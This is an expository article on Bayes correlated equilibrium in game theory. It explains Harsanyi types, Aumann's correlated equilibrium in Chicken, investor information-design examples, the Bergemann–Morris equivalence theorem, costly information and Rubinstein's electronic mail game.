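# Bayes correlated equilibrium: what can be predicted about play when the players' information is unknown

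## Games in which players do not know what others know

Bayes correlated equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. It helps an outside analyst who knows what the players want and what they can do, but not what information each player has. Economists usually predict play by looking for an equilibrium, a way of playing in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. When players are unsure about something that affects their payoffs, the equilibrium depends on their information, which the analyst can rarely observe. *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* (Bergemann and Morris, 2013) therefore describes all the outcomes that equilibrium play could produce across the different kinds of information players might have. These outcomes are the Bayes correlated equilibria. The concept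 joins two older ideas, John Harsanyi's model of private information and Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

### Why payoffs and odds are not enough

Ann and Bob each decide whether to attack or stay out. The game goes back to Carlsson and van Damme. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) uses it as the leading example. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

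| | Bob attacks | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann attacks** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Ann stays out** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoff state θ is the uncertain fact about the world on which the payoffs depend. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who attacks gets θ if the other player also attacks and θ − 1 if the other stays out. So attacking is optimal for Ann only if her expected value of θ is at least the probability she assigns to Bob staying out, and the same goes for Bob.

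Suppose θ is either −0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its expected value is 0.2. If neither player learns anything more, both attacking is an equilibrium, since each expects 0.2 from attacking and would get 0 by staying out. Both staying out is also an equilibrium, since a lone attacker would expect −0.8. If both players instead learn the state from a public announcement, neither attacks at −0.4, but both attacking is still an equilibrium at 0.8.

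Now suppose that only Ann learns the state. At θ = −0.4 she stays out whatever Bob does. Bob knows only the odds, so he must put the chance that she stays out at one half or more. That exceeds the expected θ of 0.2, so he stays out. Ann can work this out, and at θ = 0.8 she would lose 0.2 by attacking alone, so she stays out too. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which neither player attacks in either state. The payoffs and the odds are the same in all three cases, so an analyst who knew only these could not say whether a joint attack is possible.

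Knowing what each player believes about θ is not enough to predict play either. Suppose that Ann always learns the state and that, when it is 0.8, a tip tells Bob so one time in ten. Ann never finds out whether he got the tip. When he does, both players know that θ is 0.8. But Ann thinks there is a 0.9 probability that Bob has heard nothing, in which case he would stay out for the same reason as before. Since 0.9 exceeds 0.8, Ann stays out, and Bob, who can follow her reasoning, does too. After a public announcement they could have attacked together, because Ann would have known that Bob knew the state. Game theorists use the term higher-order beliefs for beliefs about what others believe, about what they believe others believe, and so on.

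### Harsanyi's types

An endless list of beliefs about beliefs is awkward to model. Harsanyi found a compact way to do it in articles of 1967 and 1968. He summarised everything a player privately knows at the outset in a single label, the player's type. Chance draws the payoff state and all the types together from one probability distribution, the common prior, which all the players start from. Each player sees only his own type and conditions on it to form beliefs about the state and the other players' types.

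In the example with the tip, with probability 1/2 the state is −0.4 and Bob hears nothing; with probability 9/20 it is 0.8 and he hears nothing; and with probability 1/20 it is 0.8 and he gets the tip. These probabilities determine the players' beliefs of every order. If Bob gets no tip, he assigns probability 10/19, or about 0.53, to the bad state and expects θ to be about 0.17. If Ann sees 0.8, she assigns probability 9/10 to Bob having no tip. She has to reason about the bad state even though she knows it did not occur, because Bob may not know that. Aumann (1987) makes the general point in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that each player must first look at the whole situation as an outside observer would, including the signals he knows he did not get.

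A strategy in such a game gives an action for each type a player might turn out to be. The strategies form a Bayes Nash equilibrium if every type of every player does as well as he can, given what he knows and given the others' strategies. Write tᵢ for player i's type, sᵢ for his strategy, uᵢ for his payoff, and s₋ᵢ and t₋ᵢ for the strategies and types of everybody else. The condition is that

E[ uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ) | tᵢ ] ≥ E[ uᵢ(a′, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), θ) | tᵢ ]

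for every player i, every type tᵢ and every other action a′ open to him. The left side is what he expects from doing as his strategy prescribes, the right side what he expects from switching to a′ while nobody else changes anything.

*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) separates a game of this kind into a basic game and an information structure. The basic game consists of the players, their actions, the payoff states, the payoffs and the prior over the states. The information structure consists of the signals that the players receive and their distribution in each payoff state. A player's type is the signal he receives. For Ann and Bob, the table and the even odds on −0.4 and 0.8 are the basic game. The silence, the announcement, Ann's private knowledge and the occasional tip are four possible information structures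 for it.

The common prior is a substantive assumption, and Aumann calls it the only element of his model that does not follow from the Bayesian approach as such. He argues that people may well hold different probabilities if they have seen different things, but that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for doing so. He also argues that the theory excludes very little without a common prior. In one of his examples, two players with different priors can each expect to win 3 in a zero-sum game. Weinstein and Yildiz are less comfortable with the assumption because, in many real situations, there was no earlier stage at which the players shared a prior and then drew signals. The modeller invents that stage to describe beliefs that the players simply have. Both points seem fair, and what follows still assumes a common prior. Bergemann and Morris describe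 their own approach as very permissive about information and less so about priors.

### Chicken with a mediator

Aumann's idea, which he first published in 1974, concerns games with no uncertainty about payoffs at all. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or yield. These are the payoffs in Aumann's version, with the row player's first:

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
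| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The usual equilibrium concept is Nash equilibrium, in which the two players choose independently and each player's choice, possibly a random one, is optimal given the other's. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 4⅔.

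Now a mediator picks one of three cells, (Yield, Yield), (Yield, Dare) or (Dare, Yield), with probability 1/3 each, and privately tells each driver only his own action. The drivers know these probabilities and are free to ignore him. A driver told to dare knows the other was told to yield, so obeying brings 7 and yielding would bring 6. A driver told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so obeying brings (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and daring would bring (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Each driver therefore does best to obey if the other does, which makes this a correlated equilibrium. Each driver expects 5, and no lottery over the three Nash equilibria could give both drivers that much, because their payoffs add up to at most 9⅓ in each equilibrium.

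The drivers are willing to follow the mediator's recommendations because each sees only their own. If both could see that the mediator had chosen (Yield, Yield), each would want to dare.

A distribution over the four cells is a correlated equilibrium if and only if it satisfies four linear inequalities, two for each player. Let p(YD) be the probability that the row player yields and the column player dares, and define p(YY), p(DY) and p(DD) in the same way. The row player obeys "yield" if 2p(YD) ≥ p(YY) and obeys "dare" if p(DY) ≥ 2p(DD). The column player's conditions are the same with p(YD) and p(DY) exchanged. The two "dare" conditions require p(YD) and p(DY) each to be at least twice p(DD). Since the four probabilities sum to one, the drivers collide at most one time in five.

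That bound holds even without a mediator. Aumann (1987) assumes only that the players share a prior and that each picks an action that maximises his expected payoff given what he has observed, which could be a traffic light, gossip or a hunch about the other driver. He proves that the resulting distribution of actions is always a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a driver yields after several different observations, and yielding is optimal after each. Then yielding is also optimal on average over them, so it would still be optimal if he knew only that he was going to yield. Conversely, any correlated equilibrium can arise this way, because a mediator's recommendation is itself something a player observes. So an analyst who knows the payoffs in the table can predict that the collision rate will be at most one in five, without knowing what the drivers observe. If the long-run rate were one in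 three, the analyst would have to be wrong about the payoffs, the drivers' rationality or the common prior.

Real people follow recommendations less reliably than these drivers. Forges and Ray's (2024) review, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, reports laboratory tests of this situation. In a version of Chicken that Duffy and Feltovich ran, subjects followed about 75 per cent of the recommendations that were in their interest and 53 per cent of those that were not. The difference is in the predicted direction. Forges and Ray list several possible reasons why subjects did not follow the other quarter of the recommendations in their interest, such as trouble with conditional probabilities or doubts about the other player's rationality, but these are hard to tell apart in the data.

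### What the analyst cannot see

In Chicken the drivers' information only helps them to coordinate. When payoffs are uncertain, as they were for Ann and Bob, players also use their information to judge what their actions are worth. The standard procedure, due to Harsanyi, is to write down an information structure and solve for its Bayes Nash equilibria. But it is hard to know which information structure to write down, because, as Bergemann and Morris observe, it is in the players' minds and need not have any observable counterpart. A regulator may be able to learn the costs and prices in an industry, but is unlikely to learn what each firm thinks its rivals think about demand. Weinstein and Yildiz suggest that the players themselves have probably articulated only part of their higher-order beliefs, so even a candid interview would not reveal the rest.

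This would matter little if small mistakes about information led to small mistakes about play. Three well-known results show that they need not.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which both players know which game they are in, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for any large finite number of steps. Their strategic situation is still very different from one with common knowledge, where the steps never end. *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) shows that even when a game has only one Nash equilibrium, and each player would strictly lose by leaving it, that equilibrium may never be played once there is an arbitrarily small probability that the payoffs are different.

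The third result, by Weinstein and Yildiz, concerns rationalizable actions, which are those a player could choose while believing that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone, and so on. When a player has several such actions, an arbitrarily small change in beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable action. Stricter solution concepts therefore add no prediction that survives small errors about beliefs.

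How worrying this last result is depends on what the analyst can assume. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that it rests on a richness condition, which in essence relaxes every assumption that some fact about payoffs is common knowledge. He considers that an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. Kajii and Morris also prove, in the working paper version of their article, that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium survives a small amount of incomplete information. Equilibrium play in any nearby game is approximately a correlated equilibrium of the original game, so if there is only one, play must be close to it.

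The bound on collisions in Chicken likewise comes from considering everything that could happen, rather than assuming what the drivers knew. Bergemann and Morris extended this approach to games with uncertain payoffs. They kept the basic game fixed and asked which combinations of actions and payoff states could arise, and how often, in a Bayes Nash equilibrium under some information structure.

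## One investor: the definition and the equivalence theorem

A single player has no other players' beliefs to consider, so only the payoff state is uncertain. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, begin with an investor deciding whether to invest in a project that is good or bad with equal probability. Investing yields x if the project is good, where x lies between 0 and 1, and loses 1 if it is bad. Not investing yields 0 in both states.

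Take x = 0.6. An investor who knows only the odds expects (0.6 − 1)/2 = −0.2 from investing, so he never invests. An investor who learns the state invests only when the project is good, which is half the time. An investor with partial information may invest more often than either of the others, as much as 80 per cent of the time.

Let p(G) be the probability that he invests when the project is good and p(B) the probability that he invests when it is bad. The analyst does not know what the investor has seen. But whatever he had seen on the occasions when he invested, he must have expected at least 0 from investing, so his payoff is also at least 0 on average over all those occasions. He invests in a good project with probability ½p(G) and in a bad one with probability ½p(B), so

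½p(G) × 0.6 − ½p(B) × 1 ≥ 0, or p(B) ≤ 0.6 p(G).

This is an obedience condition. It is exactly what would make the investor follow a mediator who recommended investing with these probabilities and told him nothing else. There is a second condition for the occasions when he stays out, since investing must not have been better then:

½[1 − p(G)] × 0.6 − ½[1 − p(B)] × 1 ≤ 0, or p(B) ≤ 0.4 + 0.6 p(G).

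Any pair of probabilities that satisfies the first condition also satisfies the second, so only the first matters here.

The investor's total probability of investing is ½[p(G) + p(B)]. It can be as low as 0 and as high as 0.8, which it reaches when p(G) = 1 and p(B) = 0.6. An adviser could produce the maximum by reporting favourably on every good project and on 60 per cent of bad ones. After a favourable report, the project is good with probability 1/1.6 = 0.625, so the expected payoff from investing is 0.625 × 0.6 − 0.375 = 0 and the investor is just willing to invest. After an unfavourable report, he knows that the project is bad. If the adviser reported favourably on only 59 per cent of bad projects, the investor would strictly prefer to invest after a favourable report, and the total would fall only to 0.795.

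The possible outcomes (p(B), p(G)) form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), where the investor knows nothing; (0, 1), where he knows the state; and (0.6, 1), where he gets the adviser's report.

### An investor who already knows something

The analyst often knows a little about the player's information. Suppose that the investor has a private signal that is favourable with probability 0.8 when the project is good and 0.2 when it is bad, and that he may know more. If he knew only the signal, he would invest when it was favourable, since investing would be worth 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28, and stay out when it was unfavourable, since investing would be worth 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.68. He would then invest half the time.

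Further information could move that figure up or down, but obedience now has to hold after each signal separately. Write p(G,+) for the probability that he invests in a good project after a favourable signal, p(G,−) for the same after an unfavourable one, and likewise for bad projects. After a favourable signal he is inclined to invest, so the demanding condition is the one that makes him willing to stay out:

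0.8 × 0.6 × [1 − p(G,+)] ≤ 0.2 × [1 − p(B,+)].

After an unfavourable signal the demanding condition is the one that makes him willing to invest:

0.2 × 0.6 × p(G,−) ≥ 0.8 × p(B,−), or p(B,−) ≤ 0.15 p(G,−).

The other two conditions follow from these.

Total investment is lowest if he never invests after an unfavourable signal and invests as rarely as possible after a favourable one. If p(B,+) = 0, the first inequality implies that after a favourable signal he stays out of at most 0.2/0.48 = 5/12 of the good projects, so p(G,+) is at least 7/12. At that minimum, p(G) = 0.8 × 7/12 ≈ 0.467 and p(B) = 0, so the total is about 0.233. Total investment is highest if he always invests after a favourable signal and, after an unfavourable one, invests in every good project and 15 per cent of the bad ones. Then p(G) = 1 and p(B) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.32, so the total is 0.66.

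*Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) works through the same problem with a bank depositor in place of the investor. In the investor's terms, its result reduces all the conditions to p(B) ≤ 0.6 p(G) − 0.28, which gives the same two limits. Halving both sides and rearranging gives ½[0.6 p(G) − p(B)] ≥ 0.14. The left side is the investor's expected profit, and 0.14 is what he could earn by following only his own signal. Extra information cannot make a lone decision maker worse off, so his expected profit must be at least 0.14, and in this example the analyst can conclude nothing more.

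The same formula gives the range for signals of other accuracies:

| Accuracy of the investor's own signal | Lowest total investment | Highest total investment |
|---|---|---|
| up to 62.5% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.233 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.367 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A signal with accuracy below 62.5 per cent does not narrow the range, because the investor would stay out after either reading if the signal were his only information.

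### The general definition

For a game with several players, write a for a list of everybody's actions, a₋ᵢ for the actions of everybody except player i, and ψ(θ) for the prior probability of payoff state θ. An outcome μ gives a probability μ(a, θ) to each combination of actions and state. It is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, or BCE, if it meets two conditions. It must agree with the prior,

Σ_a μ(a, θ) = ψ(θ) for every state θ,

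and it must satisfy obedience,

Σ_{a₋ᵢ, θ} μ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every action aᵢ and every alternative a′. The bracket is what player i gains by playing aᵢ and not a′ when the others play a₋ᵢ and the state is θ. The sum runs over everything he does not know when he has heard only "play aᵢ". Dividing it by the probability of that recommendation would give his expected gain from obeying, but the sign would be the same. With only one payoff state, the definition reduces to Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

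If the players are known to have some signals already, the distribution must include them too. Let tᵢ be player i's initial signal, t the list of signals and π(t|θ) their probability in state θ. The distribution becomes μ(a, t, θ), and summing it over a must give ψ(θ)π(t|θ). Obedience must hold for each combination of a signal tᵢ and a recommendation aᵢ, where the sum runs over the other players' signals as well as their actions and the state. Summing μ over t then gives the outcome.

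Bergemann and Morris's version with two investors shows how the other player's action affects the result. Each investor has the same payoffs as before and no initial signal, but gets an extra ε if both invest. Suppose someone wants each of them to invest as often as possible. Both can always invest in a good project. If ε is small and positive, each can invest in a bad project with probability up to (x + ε)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1 that is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, compared with 0.6 for the lone investor. To reach this probability, the two must always invest in the same bad projects, because the possible bonus makes each more willing to invest. They can therefore share one public report. With ε = −0.1, each would rather invest alone. The highest probability is then x + ε = 0.5, and it requires that they never invest in the same bad project. They must therefore get private recommendations, and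 an investor who is told to invest does not know whether the project is good or whether the other is investing too.

### The theorem and its proof

Bergemann and Morris proved the equivalence theorem in their 2016 article on comparing information structures. The theorem is that an outcome is a BCE of a basic game if and only if it arises in a Bayes Nash equilibrium of that game under some information structure. If the players have initial signals, the information structure must include those signals and may include others.

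In an equilibrium under some information structure, player i observes a signal mᵢ and plays aᵢ with probability bᵢ(aᵢ|mᵢ). The signals and strategies together produce a probability for every combination of actions and state, and this is the outcome μ. It agrees with the prior because signals and actions cannot change how often each state occurs. It also satisfies obedience. After any signal at which player i plays aᵢ with positive probability, his expected gain from playing aᵢ rather than a′ is at least 0, because he is in equilibrium. Multiplying this gain by the probability that he receives the signal and plays aᵢ, then adding over all his signals, gives the sum in the obedience condition, which is therefore at least 0. This holds even if he randomises, because his randomisation gives him no information about the state or the other players beyond his signal.

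In the other direction, suppose an outcome μ agrees with the prior and satisfies obedience. Construct an information structure in which each player's signal names one of his actions. In state θ, the players receive the list of signals a with probability μ(a, θ)/ψ(θ). These probabilities add up to one in every state because μ agrees with the prior. If all the other players follow their signals, then player i, on seeing aᵢ, has exactly the beliefs in the obedience condition, so he cannot gain by playing anything other than aᵢ. It is therefore a Bayes Nash equilibrium for everyone to follow their signals, and its outcome is μ.

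Both arguments still hold when players have initial signals. The first adds up over the extra signals while holding tᵢ fixed, and in the second the probability of recommending a may depend on t as well as θ. Bergemann and Morris call this a revelation principle argument, after the standard result in mechanism design that lets a theorist replace complicated schemes of messages with direct ones. A player may receive several extra signals, but they affect the outcome only through the action he chooses.

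The second half of the proof shows that obeying is an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. If the players might settle on the worst one, recommendations are not enough. A later section discusses this problem.

### The union over information structures

The set of BCE is the union of the equilibrium outcomes over all information structures, so an outcome belongs to it if at least one information structure could produce it in equilibrium.

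The distinction matters for Ann and Bob, whose game had θ equal to −0.4 or 0.8. A lone attacker loses in both states, so "nobody attacks" is an equilibrium outcome whatever the players know. It is the only equilibrium outcome when Ann alone learns the state, so it is the only outcome common to all information structures. The BCE set also contains the outcome in which both players always attack, because that is an equilibrium outcome when neither learns anything. An analyst who predicted only what is common to all information structures would therefore wrongly rule out a joint attack. In the investor example, no outcome is common to all information structures, because an uninformed investor never invests and a fully informed one always invests in good projects.

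A robust prediction is a statement true of every outcome in the union, such as "the investor puts money into at most 80 per cent of projects". The statement "he invests half the time" is not robust, even though it is correct for an investor who knows the state.

Initial signals set a minimum for what the players know. If the analyst knows that Ann learns θ, the highest probability of a joint attack falls from 1 to ½, because she will never attack when θ = −0.4. Both players could still attack when θ = 0.8, since Bob might learn the state as well. To rule that out, the analyst must also know that Bob learns nothing.

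### Finding the bounds by linear programming

Both conditions in the definition are linear in the probabilities μ. If the analyst wants to predict a quantity that is also linear in μ, such as the chance of a joint attack, a player's expected payoff or total investment, its largest and smallest possible values can be found by solving two linear programs. A linear program maximises or minimises a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves it routinely. The investor's problem has four unknown probabilities, one for each combination of action and state, with one equation for each state and one obedience inequality for each action. A solution can always be found at a corner of the set, as with the report that led to 0.8. Every value between the two extremes is also possible, since a mixture of two BCE is a BCE.

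Solving for equilibrium under one known information structure is usually harder than solving for BCE. The unknowns are the players' separate strategies, so the chance that Ann and Bob both attack after given signals is the product of two unknowns, and each player's best choice depends on the other's. In a BCE the unknown is the joint distribution, so no such products appear. Bergemann and Morris remark in their 2013 article that finding what can happen under all information structures at once is often easier than solving for just one. The linear program can still become very large. Twenty players with two actions each have more than a million action profiles for every payoff state.

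Economists use the same program for two purposes. One is what Bergemann and Morris call literal information design, in which someone actually chooses what the players learn. A government that wanted as much investment as possible would choose the report that is favourable about all good projects and 60 per cent of bad ones. Apart from the labels, this is the leading example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 article on Bayesian persuasion, which is information design with one player. The scheme works only if the government commits to its rule before it sees the project. Otherwise it would want to praise every bad project as well, and an investor who expected that would ignore its reports.

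In metaphorical information design there is no such person. The analyst maximises or minimises over information structures only to find the bounds on the outcome. For example, an economist may maximise the volatility of an economy's output to find out how volatile it could be, without wanting it to be volatile. The worry about commitment disappears because nobody has made a promise that they could break. Most of what follows uses the metaphorical reading.

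### When more information means fewer outcomes

The table of signal accuracies shows that the range shrinks as the investor knows more. Each new piece of initial information adds obedience conditions without adding outcomes, because the BCE set already allows for any extra information the players could receive.

David Blackwell defined the relevant sense of "more informative" for a single player in the early 1950s. One signal is sufficient for another if adding noise to the first can produce the second. Someone with the 80 per cent signal can turn it into a 70 per cent signal by reversing it at random one time in six, since 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 0.7. Adding noise cannot turn the 70 per cent signal into the 80 per cent one. If one signal is sufficient for another, its BCE set is contained in the other's in every decision problem. If it is not sufficient, then in some decision problem its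 set contains an outcome that the other's does not.

With several players, it is less obvious what it means to have more information, because each player's signal also helps him infer what the others know. Bergemann and Morris found the right way to order information structures, which they call individual sufficiency. Suppose each player receives one signal from each of two structures. The signals from the two structures may be correlated in any way that preserves each structure's original probabilities. The first structure is individually sufficient for the second if, under some such correlation, each player who knows his signal from the first learns nothing more about the state or the others' signals from the first by also seeing his signal from the second.

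Richer signals shrink the set because any outcome that is obedient under them is also obedient under the poorer ones. When the players start with the poorer signals, a mediator can draw the richer signals privately and issue the same recommendations. Each player then knows less when he decides whether to obey, but obeying was best for him under every richer signal he might have had, so it is still best on average. Bergemann and Morris also prove the converse: if one structure is not individually sufficient for another, then in some game the first allows an outcome that the second does not. *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* (2024) extends the equivalence to the sets of predicted behaviour, so that one can compare information structures by players' observable behaviour.

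What the players know jointly is a poor guide to this order. Suppose Ann sees the result of a fair coin toss, and Bob sees the same face if θ is 0.8 and the opposite face if θ is −0.4. Together they could work out the state, but because the two states are equally likely, neither alone learns anything about θ or about what the other sees. The structure in which neither player sees anything is therefore individually sufficient for this one, and the two have the same BCE set. Telling only Ann the state gives the pair the same joint knowledge as telling only Bob, yet neither of those structures is individually sufficient for the other.

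Economists have long known that more information can make players in a game better or worse off. When the information structure is fixed, more information lets players fit their actions more closely to the state, but it also gives them more opportunities to deviate. Under BCE, only the effect on deviations remains, because the definition already allows the players any further information.

### Forges's definitions and the mediator who knows the state

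Several extensions of Aumann's concept to games with private information came before BCE. Forges (1993), in *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that existing definitions were not equivalent. They differ in what the mediator may use and in what the players must be willing to do. The table follows Bergemann and Morris's account of her five concepts, with BCE added at the top.

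| Concept | What the recommendations may depend on | What each player must be willing to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | The payoff state and all the players' signals | Obey |
| Bayesian solution | All the players' signals | Obey |
| Belief-invariant Bayesian solution | All the players' signals, but a player's own recommendation must tell him nothing about the others' signals | Obey |
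| Agent normal form correlated equilibrium | No signals; the mediator draws an action for every signal a player might have, and the player sees only the one for his actual signal | Obey |
| Communication equilibrium | The signals that the players report | Report truthfully and obey |
| Strategic form correlated equilibrium | No signals; the mediator gives each player a complete plan with an action for every signal he might have | Obey after seeing the whole plan |

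Every outcome of the other four concepts is also a Bayesian solution. The strategic form version is the narrowest, and the agent normal form and communication versions can each allow outcomes that the other does not. Forges argued that the agent normal form version is the one that fits Aumann's idea of correlated equilibrium as an expression of Bayesian rationality. She returned to some of these extensions in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006) because of a mistake in the earlier article. She also discussed a "universal Bayesian" solution, and later authors disagree about how close it comes to BCE. Denti and Ravid, whose work on costly information comes up below, treat the two as the same, while Bergemann and Morris describe her solution as the version in which the mediator has no information about the state beyond the players' own.

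BCE is weaker than all five, because its mediator may use a payoff state that the players couldn't learn even by pooling their information. Bergemann and Morris admit in their 2013 article that this "seems contrived" as a way to define a solution concept from scratch. It would be strange to assume that a market or a bank run has a real mediator who knows everything.

The investor example shows why the assumption is still needed. If the investor has no initial signal and the mediator uses only what the investor knows, the recommendations cannot depend on the state, so p(B) = p(G). Obedience requires p(B) ≤ 0.6 p(G), so both must be 0 and he never invests. That is correct for an investor who has learned nothing, but the analyst wants to allow for one who might have read a report or visited the site. Reports and site visits are useful because their findings vary with the quality of the project,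 so to include all such information the analyst must let the recommendations vary with quality too. This doesn't require anyone to know the state. A doctor can choose a test whose result depends on a patient's illness without knowing whether the patient is ill.

The mediator's access to the players' initial signals is necessary for a similar reason. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) explains that a mediator in a communication equilibrium relies on what the players tell him, while in a BCE it is as if he already knew their signals. For the investor with the 80 per cent signal, the highest total, 0.66, required recommending every good project, along with every bad project after a favourable signal but only 15 per cent of bad projects after an unfavourable one. If the mediator had to ask, an investor with a favourable signal would claim an unfavourable one, because he would still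 hear about all the good projects and would avoid most of the bad ones. Adding Bergemann and Morris's truth-telling conditions to obedience cuts the range from 0.233–0.66 to about 0.26–0.60.

The narrower range is appropriate if the extra information comes from an adviser who cannot see what the investor has seen. An analyst seldom knows whether this is true. For example, the investor's signal may be a newspaper story, and his other source may be a colleague who has read the same story and responds to it. The wider range is appropriate when the analyst does not know where the extra information comes from.

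### When players must pay for information

So far we have taken the players' information as given. But people often have to work for information, and they may not bother to learn something that won't change what they do. In the theory of rational inattention, people decide what to learn by weighing its value against its cost. Denti and Ravid (2023), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, ask which outcomes can arise when the analyst does not know these costs. They assume that learning nothing is free, that a strictly more informative signal costs strictly more, and that players can acquire whatever kind of information they choose.

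They prove that an outcome can arise in this way if and only if it is a BCE that also satisfies a condition called separation. Separation requires that if two recommendations leave a player with different beliefs about the state and the others' actions, no single action is optimal after both. Otherwise the player could take that action in both cases and save the cost of the information that tells them apart.

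The investor's highest total, 0.8, fails this test. Under the report that leads to it, he is indifferent when he hears "invest", so staying out is optimal after either message. He therefore expects 0 with the report, the same as if he never invested, and would not pay for it. But if the report is favourable for 59 per cent of bad projects, investing is strictly better after good news and the report is worth at least a small fee. When information is costly, a total of exactly 0.8 is therefore impossible, but totals arbitrarily close to it are still possible.

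It can exclude much more than that. In Denti and Ravid's example, two investors each choose between project A, project B and the market. If they choose the same project, each gets 2 if it is the better one and 1 if it is the worse one. Otherwise both get 0. Any outcome in which they always make the same choice is obedient. Suppose they sometimes both choose the market and sometimes both choose a project. An investor who is recommended the market knows that the other will also choose the market, so he gets 0 whatever he does. The project is therefore optimal after both recommendations, which violates separation. Costly information thus rules out every outcome in which the investors always make the same choice and choose the market only some of the time.

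But if the market's return is even slightly below 0, choosing it is never optimal, and these outcomes disappear from the BCE set as well. Denti and Ravid prove that for generic payoffs, meaning all but exceptional ones, outcomes that satisfy separation come arbitrarily close to every BCE. An analyst who sees only behaviour therefore usually cannot tell whether the players were given their information or paid for it.

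The players' behavior doesn't determine their welfare if they may have paid for their information. An investor who always knows the state earns 0.6 half the time, or 0.3 on average. If he had to pay to learn the state, his net gain could be anywhere between 0 and 0.3 with exactly the same investments. Denti and Ravid show that this can change what a government should do. In one of their applications, investors decide whether to attack a distressed financial institution, and a planner judges policies by the worst outcome for welfare. Strengthening the institution can improve that worst case if the investors already have their information, but has no effect on it if they have to acquire the information.

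## Two players who must coordinate over an unreliable channel

Carol and Dan each choose between two actions, A and B, and want to make the same choice. In state a they do best if both play A, and in state b if both play B. Anyone who plays B alone makes a loss in either state. This is the electronic mail game, which Rubinstein presented as a close relative of the coordinated attack problem, where two generals must attack together but can communicate only through messengers who may not arrive. These are the payoffs, with Carol's first:

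| State a | Dan plays A | Dan plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Carol plays A** | M, M | 0, −L |
| **Carol plays B** | −L, 0 | 0, 0 |

| State b | Dan plays A | Dan plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Carol plays A** | 0, 0 | 0, −L |
| **Carol plays B** | −L, 0 | M, M |

L is greater than M, and both are positive. State b has probability p, below one half. Action A is safe because it never yields less than 0. The numbers below use M = 1, L = 2 and p = 0.4.

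If a public announcement told both players the state, they could play A in state a and B in state b, and each would always get 1. But only Carol observes the state, and Dan's only information about it comes from an email exchange. In state b, Carol's computer automatically emails Dan's. His computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each email with a small probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first loss. In state a, neither computer sends anything. Each player sees only how many emails his or her own computer has sent. With ε = 0.01, the two computers send an average of 100 emails in state b, including the lost one.

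Suppose Carol's computer has sent two emails. She knows that the state is b, and she knows that Dan knows it, because his computer confirmed her first email. But her second email may have been lost, so she cannot be sure Dan knows that his confirmation arrived. After a longer exchange, the same kind of doubt remains, but at a higher level of knowledge about each other's knowledge.

### Why no number of emails is enough

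If Carol plays A when she sees state a, Dan plays A when he has received no email. If he has received none, either the state is a, which has probability 0.6, or the state is b and the network lost the first email, which has probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. He is therefore 99.3 per cent sure that the state is a and that Carol is playing A. His expected payoff is at least 0.993 from playing A and at most about −1.98 from playing B.

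Now suppose Carol's computer has sent one email and received no confirmation. She knows that the state is b. Either her email never arrived, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the network lost Dan's confirmation, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The first is slightly more likely, with a conditional probability of 1/(2 − ε), or 0.5025. In that case Dan has received nothing and plays A, as we have just seen. Even if he plays B in the other case, Carol's expected payoff from B is at most −2 × 0.5025 + 0.4975, or about −0.51. She gets 0 from A, so she plays A.

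Dan faces the same problem after one unanswered email. Either Carol never got his confirmation, in which case she plays A, or she got it and the network lost her reply. The first is slightly more likely, and since L exceeds M, a chance above one half that Carol will play A is enough to rule out B. Dan therefore plays A too. The same argument applies to Carol after two emails, and so on, so both play A however many emails they send, and each expects 0.6 instead of 1. This holds for any nonzero ε, however small.

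The first step assumed that Carol plays A in state a, so *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) states only that there is a unique equilibrium in which she does. In another equilibrium, both players play B in every state. If Carol sees state a and expects Dan to play B, both actions bring her 0, so she has no reason to switch. This equilibrium is fragile, because any penalty, however small, for both playing B in state a would make A strictly better for her there.

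### One email works better than a hundred

Coordination fails because of the confirmations. Suppose Carol's computer sends one email in state b and Dan's computer never replies. Carol then believes there is a 0.99 probability that Dan received it. If he plays B on receipt, her expected payoff from B is 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, so she plays B. If Dan receives the email, he knows that the state is b and that Carol is playing B, so he plays B too. They therefore coordinate on B 99 per cent of the time when the state is b.

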